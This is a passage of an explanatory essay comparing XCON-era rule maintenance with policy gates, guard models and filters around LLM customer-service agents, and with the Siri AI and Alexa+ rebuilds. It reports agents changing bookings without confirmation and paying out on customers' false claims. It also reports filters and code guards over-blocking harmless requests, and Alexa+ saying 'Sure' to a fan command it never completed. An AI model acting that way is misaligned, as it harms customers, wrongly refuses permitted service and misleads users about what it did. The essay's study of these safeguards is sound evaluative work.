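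A later count in Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an article based on a 1983 talk, puts the total at 2,500. *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history from KubeDojo, gives 3,300 for November 1983, along with 5,500 component descriptions. The last figure is from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen's *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987).

| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
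| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after the rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1983, Polit's count | 2,500 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Getting R1 ready for regular use took less than one person-year, not counting the experts' time, but Digital then set up a group of twelve to run and extend it: a manager, three people to collect component data, five to maintain and develop the rules, and three to handle problem reports and help other departments use the program. Each rule programmer needed about three months to become proficient in the language. According to Polit, who worked at Digital, the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over maintenance. The company later trained such staff with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest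 cost of an expert system.

### Changing half the rules every year

Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. About half of its 6,200 rules changed each year, or roughly 12 every working day. This figure alone does not measure the work involved, since a corrected part number and a redesigned subtask can each count as a changed rule.

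Digital developed a new rule language called RIME to make changes easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), who were engineers at AT&T, give part of the reason in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*. Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for any one person to maintain, so the company divided the rules into modules in which maintainers could specialise. In the power supply example, this would limit how many other rules a person has to know before editing rule 2. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version's potential while Digital was still writing it, so their assessment does not show that maintenance later became easier.

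No rule language could have removed most of this work, because Digital kept changing its products. A new disk drive requires new configuration knowledge in any notation. The AT&T team found that some of its own products changed almost as fast as Digital's. Better structure can make each change easier and safer, but the company's engineers and salespeople determine the number and timing of changes.

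### Whether it was worth the cost

The experts who tested R1 in 1979 thought it would probably do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University lecture page. The same page says the system needed expensive rewriting to keep it working. If the estimate is even roughly right, the savings could have paid for a very large maintenance team. A hundred people at $100,000 a year each would have cost $10 million a year.

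Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from people who built or maintained the systems. For instance, in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, members of Digital's team recount a decade of lessons. These insiders know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as why a rule exists or what an expert forgot to mention. They are also believable when they report bad news about their own work, as McDermott did when he reported that 40% of orders led to problem reports.

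Case histories are less reliable about how hard the work was, because that depends on who did it and when. In 1980 McDermott called extending R1's knowledge "quite easy", but he had written the program himself and it had 772 rules. Soloway and colleagues described a program eight times that size, which many people had edited. Both accounts may well be right, but a company that relied only on McDermott's would have budgeted too little for maintenance.

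We also can't tell from the builders' accounts whether another method would have cost less. McDermott thought it unlikely that anyone could have written a conventional program nearly as quickly. Digital's earlier failures support his view, but they don't show what maintaining such a program for a decade would have cost.

Case histories of maintaining expert systems may be especially biased towards systems that lasted. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, describe a rule base that turned astronomers' proposals into the detailed parameters needed to schedule observations. They call it one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation. If so, most projects ended before anyone could write about maintaining them, and some may have ended because nobody could afford the maintenance.

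### Describing products instead of steps

The AT&T team knew about XCON's difficulties and tried a different design for PROSE, a program that configured telephone network equipment. Most of its knowledge base described which combinations of parts were valid, rather than what to do next. For example, one kind of shelf had seven slots for two types of circuit pack. If $d$ is the number of packs that carry signals and $m$ the number that monitor them, the shelf must satisfy

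$$d \le 7 - m$$

This formula does not depend on which rule fires first. PROSE could use the same description to produce a configuration and to check one that a customer had worked out by hand. The language also detected many contradictions when developers compiled or tested the knowledge base, whereas R1's language chose between competing rules. Before PROSE, getting a specification for one product to the factory generally took 7 to 14 days, but PROSE could deliver a valid order at the push of a button. This account again comes from the system's builders, and the speed of ordering does not measure how much maintenance PROSE needed.

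Wright and colleagues at AT&T also found that marketing had imposed some constraints, and that others made a product easier to order or cheaper to manufacture. An engineer can work out the reason for a hardware constraint, such as the seven-slot limit, by looking at the shelf, but can't work out the reason for a marketing decision that way. If the knowledge base records a marketing restriction without the reason for it, a later maintainer may not know whether it is safe to remove or whom to ask.

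## Tests of rules placed around language models

An LLM can apply a rule written in ordinary English, so nobody has to translate it into a rule language as Digital's programmers did. But the model may misinterpret the rule or fail to apply it. Many companies therefore also enforce rules with ordinary software, and researchers have compared the two approaches in simulated customer service.

### Four kinds of wrapper

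The simplest wrapper is a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation, such as the airline's 24-hour refund rule. When a passenger asks for her money back, the model finds that her booking is 20 hours old and calls the airline's refund function, which programmers call a tool. If the booking is 30 hours old, the model should refuse, but if it miscalculates the booking's age, the tool may issue the refund anyway.

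A scripted flow sets the steps of a conversation in advance. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early NVIDIA toolkit for building such flows. For each message, the LLM first uses the developer's examples to write a short label for the meaning, such as "ask for refund". If the label matches a flow, ordinary software takes the next step from that flow, such as asking for the booking reference. If no flow matches, the LLM chooses the next step.

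A learned component therefore determines whether the scripted rule applies. The LLM can write new labels, whereas AT&T's router chose from a fixed list of call types. Labels from gpt-3.5-turbo varied so much that Rebedea and colleagues suggested matching them by similarity. Suppose a passenger complains that the airline moved her flight by nine hours. If the LLM labels this "ask for refund", the flow denies a refund because she booked three days ago. If it writes "report schedule change", no flow applies and the LLM answers without one.

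A check in code, often called a gate, can refuse a model's tool call before it runs, as the timestamp check on refunds does. This resembles action masking, except that the model receives a reason for the refusal and can try something else.

Filters check text, such as a reply that promises a refund the gate has blocked, instead of actions. In the 2023 toolkit, the filters for harmful content worked by prompting an LLM. With filters on both input and output, gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 2% of helpful requests and close to 99% of harmful ones, up from 93% without filters.

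The toolkit was still being developed in late 2026. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe a newer engine that runs input and output filters in parallel and leaves unsupported flows to the older one. In version 0.24, each check can return an explicit decision to allow, block or change the content. That version also fixed some silent failures, which users had little reason to notice, as with the hospital alerts that stopped appearing. According to NVIDIA, one function had returned a passing result when the requested checks could not run, and the toolkit had counted errors in reading a safety model's answer as successful checks.

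### Scoring compliance with an operating policy

Many tests of whether models follow an operating policy descend from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built for the company Sierra. One LLM plays a customer with a written goal. The model under test serves this customer at a simulated airline or shop, using that business's policy and a set of tools. A program then compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the customer received any required information.

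A company needs the right result every time, so Yao and colleagues also measured the chance that a task succeeds in all of $k$ attempts. If it succeeded in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A task that succeeds in four of five trials scores 80% for one attempt, 60% for two and 20% for four. In 2024, gpt-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in one attempt. Its shop score for eight attempts in a row was about 25%.

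Models have improved greatly since then. In Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best text models score about 85%. Voice models' scores on the same tasks rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) made the test harder by spreading a bank's products, procedures and rules over 698 documents. The best model completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the documents each task required, the best score was 39.7%. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score, 51.3%, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which uses the same framework.

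These scores can miss violations that leave the database correct. Yao and colleagues give the example of a model that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm it. AutomationBench-AA, a newer benchmark listed by Artificial Analysis, addresses this by counting only the objectives that a model completes without violating a guardrail.

The simulated customers are another weakness. Shi and colleagues had people read 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulator made an error that could prevent success. But a simulator can follow its script and still behave unlike a real customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced simulated users with people on 165 of the original tasks to measure the difference. The latter also notes that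 later audits found faults in some tasks and their scoring. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* includes corrections, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

### Policy in instructions and in code

Reddy, Challaram and Basu used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026). Some of the benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini, a small older model, 78% of failures left a wrong record without any error message.

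Reddy and colleagues then added four hand-written gates covering cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers, and changes to records the model had not yet read. The share of successful trials rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second run with three times as many trials produced almost the same gain. With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

The cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain with gpt-4o-mini, and all 161 of its blocks were justified. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. Gates added little in the simulated shop because its tools already checked most of the relevant conditions. If one of these gates crashes, the action goes ahead, which avoids needless refusals but can leave the airline unprotected.

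In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had an LLM draft the gate's rules from the written policy. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, served the customers, and its instructions included the policy whether or not the gate was in place. A separate set of hand-written rules counted the violations.

| | Airline, instructions only | Airline, with gate | Shop, instructions only | Shop, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
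| Changes sent to the database | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Successful trials | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Successful without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The model made fewer changes with the airline gate, and nearly all of the reduction was in changes that broke the policy. Permitted changes fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. The rise in successful airline trials was statistically significant for two, three or four attempts in a row, but not for a single attempt.

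The most common violation was changing a record without the customer's confirmation, and the count depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If a customer says "yes" to two changes at once, the strict reading still requires a new confirmation before the second change. The airline violation rate without the gate is 66.3% on that reading and 36.8% if one "yes" covers both changes. The gate helps a great deal on either reading, but the 66.3% figure exaggerates how badly the model behaved without it.

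Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested stronger models on the airline tasks and found that code guards could also do harm. An LLM had written these guards from the policy as Python programs, which received the proposed action but not the conversation. The alternative was a second copy of the model, which read the conversation, the policy and a checklist, then approved or blocked each change. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in all four trials.

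| | Instructions only | With code guards | With a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

Sonnet's score dropped because the code guards blocked too many actions. On the 26 tasks that required a change to a booking, Sonnet scored 50% with instructions alone, 19% with code guards and 58% with a second model. When GPT 5.4 had to review its own proposed actions against the same policy and checklist, its overall score rose by only 4 points, compared with 12 for the separate check.

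Code worked better for Yu and colleagues because their gate kept a record of the customer's confirmations, which the guards in the other study had no access to, and because their model broke the policy more often, so a gate had more to correct. They also built their own version of the second-model check and found no significant difference in task success between it and their gate. The second model made simulations take 74% longer on average. When a smaller local model did the checking, 16% of tasks succeeded five times in a row, compared with 32% for the gate.

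None of these comparisons included Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which led Artificial Analysis' general index in September 2026. Stronger models may need a gate less often, so the gains may be smaller for them.

### Mistakes in the gate's own rules

Drafting rules with an LLM saves work, but a gate strictly enforces even a bad draft. The shop's policy told staff to authenticate customers before doing anything else. The LLM turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been identified. Because the rule also blocked the two look-ups that identify customers, no conversation could have got past it.

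Yu and colleagues therefore checked each draft automatically, much as Suwa and colleagues had checked ONCOCIN's rules. The program looked for faults such as rules that blocked the step needed to satisfy them, or rules that used information the tool did not receive. With all the checks switched off, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 shop rules could never work properly.

A rule can pass all these checks and still misstate the policy. One phone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The LLM drafted a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is when the company wants to send them. The researchers caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations that had ended successfully, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

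Replaying old conversations takes few resources, so a company could also do it whenever it changes a rule. The test covers only situations that have already occurred, and a model's successful conversations may contain violations that the scoring missed. A person still has to check why a rule blocks something.

### Where coverage gaps move

Scores of about 85% with customers who phrase their requests freely suggest that wording is a much smaller problem for LLMs than it was for grammars. Situations that no rule covers remain a problem. In one of Rebedea and colleagues' examples, there is a flow for booking bus tickets but none for flights. If a customer asks to book a flight, the LLM should generate steps similar to those in the bus flow. This helps if flights and buses have similar rules, but the steps are the model's guess at a policy.

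A gate can omit rules that the written policy contains. Yu and colleagues' compiler drafted rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve sections of the shop policy. An audit then found that the separate checker had missed refunds to the wrong card and exchanges of an item for the same item. After the researchers added a rule for each to the checker, the measured violation rate in the shop with the gate rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the checker now counted violations that the gate had already been letting through.

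Other gaps arise when software translates a request into the fields that a rule checks. The airline's policy bars passengers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them upgrade the cabin if the flights stay the same. Both changes use the same tool, and the compiled rule checked only the fare and the tool, so it also blocked legitimate upgrades even though the LLM had understood the passenger.

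Some facts appear nowhere in the proposed action. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the airline's 43 requirements depended on the conversation or on earlier look-ups. For instance, a booking looks the same to a guard whether or not the passenger agreed to it. Let $A$ be the proposed action, $H$ the history before it, and $p(H,A)$ the probability that the action complies with the policy. A guard that sees only $A$ has an unavoidable extra squared error of

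$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(p(H,A) \mid A\big)\big]$$

If half of all otherwise identical booking requests follow a confirmation and half do not, $p$ is 1 or 0 with equal chance and this error is 0.25. The guard's best estimate is always 50%, and more computation cannot improve it, because the guard has no information about whether a request followed a confirmation. In a related test, Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from the second model, and success on tasks that required a change fell from 26% to zero.

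A gate that reads the conversation must again handle the different ways people say the same thing. Kang and colleagues describe an earlier system that searched messages for hand-picked keywords, which fails when a customer agrees in other words. *VeriGuard* (2025) instead uses an LLM to fill in the fields that its policy code acts on. Even if that code is formally correct, it can act on a field that the LLM filled in wrongly, much as an older phone system could follow its rules after mistaking "Boston" for "Austin".

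When a policy fills hundreds of documents, the model may also fail to find the right rule. In the bank test, Claude 4.5 Opus retrieved 57% of the necessary documents with one search method, while GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning retrieved 28%. Some searches also started from a wrong assumption. For example, many models considered only credit cards when asked which account had the highest referral bonus. Shi and colleagues attributed about 23% of failures to inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions.

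### Conflicting instructions

Tests of conflicting instructions usually concern who gave the instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes an instruction hierarchy, which gives some sources priority over others. For example, if an airline's instructions conflict with a passenger's, the model should follow the airline's. The review *Prompt Governance?* (2026) cites studies in which models resolved such conflicts with only moderate accuracy, and one in which they sometimes followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones. Reordering the instructions or adding more could also make the output less stable.

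Clearer wording may help less than hoped. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes both vague instructions, such as "Respect the instruction hierarchy", and explicit ones that rank the sources and specify what to do if a conflict remains. The instructions mainly changed how readily a model refused, rather than how well it told acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. If the same is true of refunds, a sterner instruction would prevent more improper payments but also make the model refuse more passengers who qualify. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) explores using a separate prompt to make the model look for a specific conflict before it answers.

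Ranking sources cannot settle the conflict between the airline's rules on recent bookings and promotional fares, because both come from the airline. The customer-service benchmarks largely avoid such cases. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy allowed only one outcome, and Shi and colleagues' method of building documents minimised accidental clashes. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow a consistent policy, which a real company may not have.

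The bank test includes rules that interact. One customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending. The model has to work out that the limit increase must come first, but many models handled the requests in the order the customer made them. Mistakes of this kind accounted for about 5% of failures.

Code can resolve conflicts between rules consistently, though not always as the company would want. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that applies the highest-priority rule when several approval rules match, as CLIPS did. Reddy and colleagues run their gates in a fixed order, and the first failed gate determines the result.

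In Yu and colleagues' system, rules can only block actions. Suppose the airline used it with two refund rules, one blocking refunds on bookings older than 24 hours and the other blocking refunds on promotional fares. A passenger who bought a promotional fare three hours ago would pass the first rule but fail the second, so the gate would refuse her a refund. Nobody would see a conflict, even if the airline had meant the 24-hour rule to protect every passenger.

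The researchers' automatic checks catch only some conflicts between rules. If two rules require a record to be in contradictory states before the same action, the program removes both rules from that action. But the checks mostly examine rules one at a time. The researchers constructed two rules that each passed the checks but together left the model unable to proceed, because one blocked a step that the other required.

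### Customers who press for exceptions or misstate facts

A model that relies on a customer for facts may act on a mistake or a lie. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the bank's system reports that a dispute is still under review, but the customer says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many models paid without checking. Trusting customers' statements too much accounted for about 4% of failures, although most tasks did not test for it.

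Kang and colleagues tested two false claims on 24 airline tasks in which the model should refuse. The table shows the share of tasks on which GPT 5.4 succeeded in all four trials.

| | Instructions only | With a second model |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim | 75% | 100% |
| Customer claims a supervisor approved | 75% | 88% |
| Customer claims to have verified their identity | 71% | 96% |

The claims made almost no difference when the model had only its instructions, but it already failed a quarter of the tasks without the claims. The second model did better in every case, though it failed three more of the 24 tasks with the supervisor story than without it. With so few tasks, the difference between the two claims could easily be chance.

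For many such claims, the airline can check its records. Yu and colleagues' gate accepts facts only from tools and the customer's messages, never from the model's statements. If the model outputs a false statement that a passenger has agreed to a change, the gate ignores it. A passenger's message is good evidence that she agrees to a change but poor evidence that she booked this morning, so a designer has to decide which source to trust for each fact.

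Checking records doesn't stop the passenger who moves her flight to get a new booking timestamp, because every fact the gate checks is true. A model that took the rule's purpose into account might detect what she was doing, but these tests don't measure whether it would.

Some indirect routes are legitimate rather than gaming. In one of Yao and colleagues' tasks, a passenger wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The correct response is to refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook, which the airline allows and which gives her much of what she wanted.

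The tests are weak evidence of how often customers would try such things, because simulated customers follow a script and have no money at stake. The τ-trait variant of the benchmark, described in *CAST* (2026), gives simulated customers more varied behaviour, but their incentives are still artificial. Some people also try to evade a model's safeguards, and *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) warns against relying on instructions alone to stop them.

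### Over-blocking by filters

A filter that reacts to single words will block harmless messages. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The paper's own filter, a trained model, wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark of questions that merely sound dangerous.

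Other trained filters do worse on such questions. *PGuard* (2026) combines XSTest with a similar benchmark and reports that versions of its filter wrongly blocked 6% to 15% of requests, while two rival filters blocked 17% and 22%. On more ordinary harmless text, PGuard's versions blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of users' messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies. If the errors on messages and replies were independent, filtering both would interrupt roughly 6% to 8% of harmless exchanges.

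As with the sepsis alerts, most of the messages a filter blocks are harmless if abuse is rare, even when the filter's error rate is low. Suppose an airline receives 100,000 messages a month, of which 100 are abusive. A filter that blocks 99% of the abusive messages and 4% of the others would block 99 abusive messages and about 4,000 harmless ones. Passengers usually can't override a filter the way clinicians can dismiss a needless alert. The airline could send uncertain cases to staff instead of blocking them, but staff would then have about 4,000 extra messages to review each month.

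If a filter is itself a model, a company can't be certain when it will fire, even if the filter's policy is written in plain English. A rule that fires on a classifier's score has the same problem. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' system of the same name, describes a filter that stops confidential data from reaching an LLM used for programming. With the same written policy, the filter scored between 86.4% and 96.5% on the paper's main measure, depending on which of four LLMs applied the policy.

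If a filter depends on a model, changing the model can change which messages the filter blocks, even if nobody has edited the rule. A company that uses such a filter needs to rerun its tests whenever it changes the model. A fixed list of words would behave the same way after the change, but it would miss paraphrases.

### Fixed rules or trained judgement

Supporters of fixed rules argue that a company should not have to hope that its software will follow its policies. *From Alignment to Access Control* calls a policy written into the model's instructions a "Pretty Please" request, and recommends enforcing policies outside the model wherever they are precise enough.

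The airline's 24-hour cancellation limit is precise enough to check with code. When Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge a sample of actions, it wrongly classified four bookings made 23 hours earlier as outside the limit. A program that compares two timestamps will not make that mistake, and it gives the same result every time. Yu and colleagues' gate also reports which rule blocked an action and the sentence of policy behind it. An auditor can check that explanation, whereas an LLM's account of its own decision may not describe what caused it.

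The argument for judgement is strongest in situations the rule writer did not foresee. A gate applies the airline's 24-hour rule even to the passenger whose flight the airline moved by nine hours, although the airline never meant the rule for that case. Writing more rules helps only with exceptions someone has thought of, and even R1's experts had missed many.

OpenAI's published rules for its models have moved somewhat towards judgement. But in March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defended a chain of command, in which models follow the company's specification and the applicable instructions of developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. OpenAI argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

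In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people want. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, because more capable models need to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. It kept firm boundaries and human oversight, so models have more discretion but still work within rules.

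The change does not show how much discretion an airline should give a model over refunds. The benchmarks don't help much either, because they mostly score cases with one right answer under the policy. To find out, someone would have to collect unusual cases, have experienced staff decide them, and compare the model's decisions with theirs. Even good staff would sometimes disagree, as people do about whether one "yes" covers two changes.

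Until it has such evidence, the airline can let the model identify possible exceptions without letting it approve refunds. The code still blocks refunds on bookings older than 24 hours, but the model is instructed to pass a case to staff, with a short explanation, if the rule does not seem to fit. If the model misjudges a case, a member of staff loses a few minutes or a passenger gets the refusal she would have got anyway. The passenger whose flight moved by nine hours has a chance of reaching someone who can approve her refund. But passengers will learn which explanations get them to a person, just as callers learned to press 0, so the airline also needs to check what happens to the cases the model passes on.

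## Case reports from assistants rebuilt on or wrapped around language models

Apple and Amazon put LLMs into assistants that people already used every day for timers, lights and music, whereas compliance benchmarks use simulated customers. Both companies showed an LLM-based version, could not release it on schedule, and say they then rebuilt the assistant. Their executives have explained some of the reasons, and users have described how simple commands worked afterwards.

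### Apple's first attempt

In June 2024, Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that would find information in a user's messages and emails and carry out more actions inside apps. The actions relied on app intents, functions that an app makes available for Siri to call. A user could ask for the podcast a friend had sent, and Siri would find it, whichever app it had arrived in, and perhaps play it. Apple released other parts of the plan, such as typing to Siri, but not these two abilities.

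A year later, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, explained the delay in an interview reported in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025). He said that Apple had planned two versions of the underlying architecture. The first was working shortly before the demonstration, and Apple was confident it could release it by December 2024 or the following spring. Engineers spent months improving it, but its limitations kept it below the quality Apple wanted. In spring 2025 Apple announced the delay and moved to the second version. *Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025), an account of the same conversation, adds that Apple had built its original demonstrations on the first version.

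Federighi gave no error rates and did not say what the limitations were. He also denied that Apple had started over. He said the first version was "sort of half" of the second, and that Apple was now extending it across the whole of Siri.

A Bloomberg report on a staff meeting in August 2025 gives a more specific explanation than Apple's public account. According to MacRumors' summary, Federighi told employees that Apple had tried to merge two systems, one for existing commands and one based on LLMs, and had realised that the hybrid would not work. Reece (2025) gives much the same account in a short note, but relies on the same Bloomberg report, so the note isn't independent confirmation.

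The two accounts are compatible. If the old system kept handling the existing commands and an LLM handled the new requests, the LLM part could be the "half" that Apple later extended. This is an inference, because Federighi did not describe the first version that way in the public interview.

Neither account explains why the merger failed. One possible difficulty is that something has to decide which system gets each request. Suppose this router picks a suitable system with probability $c$, that system then succeeds with probability $s$, and a request sent to the wrong system always fails. The overall success rate is

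$$c \times s$$

With $c = 0.95$ and $s = 0.98$, it is about 93%, and no improvement to either system can raise it above 95%. Some requests need both systems. If a user says "find the podcast Joz sent me and play it at six", the LLM has to find the podcast and the command system has to schedule it. A later "make that seven" works only if both have the same record of the conversation. Any such hybrid could plausibly have these problems, but Apple has not said whether its system did.

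### Siri AI

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, which it described as "rebuilt from the ground up". According to the announcement (Apple, 2026), Siri AI's models run partly on the user's device and partly on Apple's servers. A component called the system orchestrator connects Siri to a search index and an "App Toolbox", both of which work entirely on the device. The toolbox is presumably a set of functions that Siri can call in apps. If so, a model interprets the request, but ordinary software still carries it out. Apple used Google's Gemini models to train the models behind Siri AI, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

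Apple released Siri AI on September 14, 2026, as a beta for devices set to English. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on October 26 (AppleInsider, *Siri AI expands to five more languages*, 2026). On November 9, Siri AI was still a beta with no date for a full launch (Stinson, *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, 2026). Users have to turn it on and can go back to the old assistant, now called Siri Classic.

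At launch, Siri AI was available in the European Union on Mac and Vision Pro but not on iPhone or iPad. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the EU's Digital Markets Act and says regulators rejected all of its proposed solutions. Apple was also still working through regulatory requirements in China. These gaps are therefore weak evidence of how well the technology works.

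Early reviews of Siri AI were often favourable. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*, was satisfied with all its main features after a month with a test version. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, considered its models worse than the competition's but still called the product "a breath of fresh air". Viticci saw its advantages as being built into the device, knowing about the user, and being able to act in the apps people use every day, which suggests that much of its value came from its connections to other software.

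Some users had trouble with the simplest commands. *Siri is broken* (davep, 2026) describes setting timers and reminders by speaking to a watch. These requests had been almost instant because the device processed speech itself. With the new Siri, they took about 20 seconds at best and usually failed, sometimes with a message that the user's main device was unavailable. That message points to a connection problem rather than a misunderstood request. According to Apple's announcement, Siri AI works on a watch only with a compatible iPhone nearby, so the rebuild may have made timers depend on a second device.

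Stinson quotes an iPhone owner who asked Siri AI to tick some items off a grocery list and read out the rest. It ticked off the items but read out only some of the remaining ones, and it gave the same incomplete answer when the owner tried again. Either the list function returned too few items or the model left some out. A user can't tell which from the answer, but a log of what the function returned would show it. Other users complained that Siri AI failed to turn on lights or did not register commands in certain accents.

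### Alexa+

Amazon demonstrated an LLM-based Alexa in September 2023. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that this was only a demonstration and that the product was still not ready in June 2024. Researchers who had worked on the model said Amazon lacked the data and specialised chips to compete with its rivals. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, which had a different design from the earlier Alexa, where developers defined commands with sample phrases.

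Panos Panay, Amazon's head of devices, told The Verge's reviewer that nothing of the "classic" Alexa remained in Alexa Plus (Pattison Tuohy, 2025, *With Alexa Plus, Amazon finally reinvents its best product*). Amazon could have kept the old assistant and added a separate one that was good at conversation, but he thought this would miss the point.

Panay used a timer to explain why the work took so long. Users of the old Alexa asked for a timer directly, but a user of Alexa+ can mention cooking a turkey, and Alexa+ can offer a timer and set it for the right length of time. To start the timer, the LLM has to call its application programming interface (API), the fixed format in which one program asks another to do something. Engineers had to connect the LLM to the API and make sure that the model did not invent anything.

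Amazon says in its technical account that the extra engineering was needed because LLMs do not come with the ability to use APIs and may answer the same question differently each time, which is a problem when they control devices. Amazon therefore built a layer that lets the models call the APIs of tens of thousands of services and devices, including several in a row. For example, Alexa+ can book a restaurant through one service and then text the plan to a friend. Elsewhere, Amazon explains that an "expert" is a group of such APIs, with the systems and instructions for one kind of task. If a company has no suitable API, Alexa+ can try to use its website as a person would.

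All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025) describes the change for outside developers. Developers offer a service through a simple API, and Alexa's models handle the conversation. They no longer have to guess how customers will phrase a request, but they still have to decide what the service can do.

Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa, says that more than 70 models now support it. *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era*, an article from the Association for Advancing Automation, uses marriage proposals to show how the way Alexa's replies are produced has changed. The old Alexa had received more than a million proposals by 2017. Staff wrote its replies to them, and comedy writers supplied its jokes. Amazon now influences replies through training, and when the article's writer proposed, Alexa+ declined with a new joke. An editor can read every hand-written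 reply before release but can only sample the ones a model might generate. This matters little for marriage proposals but would matter much more for pleas for help, which older assistants mostly answered with prewritten text.

Rausch also reports that customers who moved to Alexa+ listened to 25% more music. This is evidence that they liked something about it, but it doesn't measure whether Alexa+ correctly carried out commands such as turning off a fan.

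### Timers, lights and a bathroom fan

The most informative public test of Alexa+ on household commands comes from Pattison Tuohy, in *Alexa Plus is smarter — but it’s not yet smart enough*, who had used it at home for a few months in 2025:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Dim the lights, lower the thermostat, lock the door, turn off the upstairs lights and set a reminder, all in one request | Worked |
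| Turn on the lights or adjust the thermostat | Worked, and fast enough |
| Give the weather or play a song | Sometimes took more than 10 seconds |
| Run the bathroom fan for 15 minutes | No consistent result in a dozen attempts |

When asked to run a fan for 15 minutes, the old Alexa did so. Alexa+ sometimes said it had to create a routine, which is a stored automation, and then did not run the routine. At other times it said "Sure", turned the fan on and never turned it off.

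Pattison Tuohy explains that the LLM translates each request for deterministic software that operates the device. The reviewer assumes that the fan failed because the model translated the request wrongly or because the API had a gap. Both are plausible, but they need different repairs. If the fan's API accepts a duration, the model may have left it out. If the API offers only "on" and "off", the model has to schedule a second call for 15 minutes later, and some part of the system has to make that call. A record of the calls could show which explanation is right, but a reviewer at home doesn't have one.

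"Sure" was the wrong reply, whichever part failed. An assistant could avoid this mistake by confirming a timed command only after the software reports that it has scheduled the second step.

At one point the assistant switched back to the old Alexa's voice to say that something had gone wrong. This suggests that the rebuild kept at least one old error message, but not that the old software was still interpreting requests.

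Pattison Tuohy also found that Alexa+ had never unlocked a door or turned up the heating unprompted. This is reassuring, but one home can't rule out rare errors. If an error has probability $p$ on each command, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent commands is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a rough upper limit:

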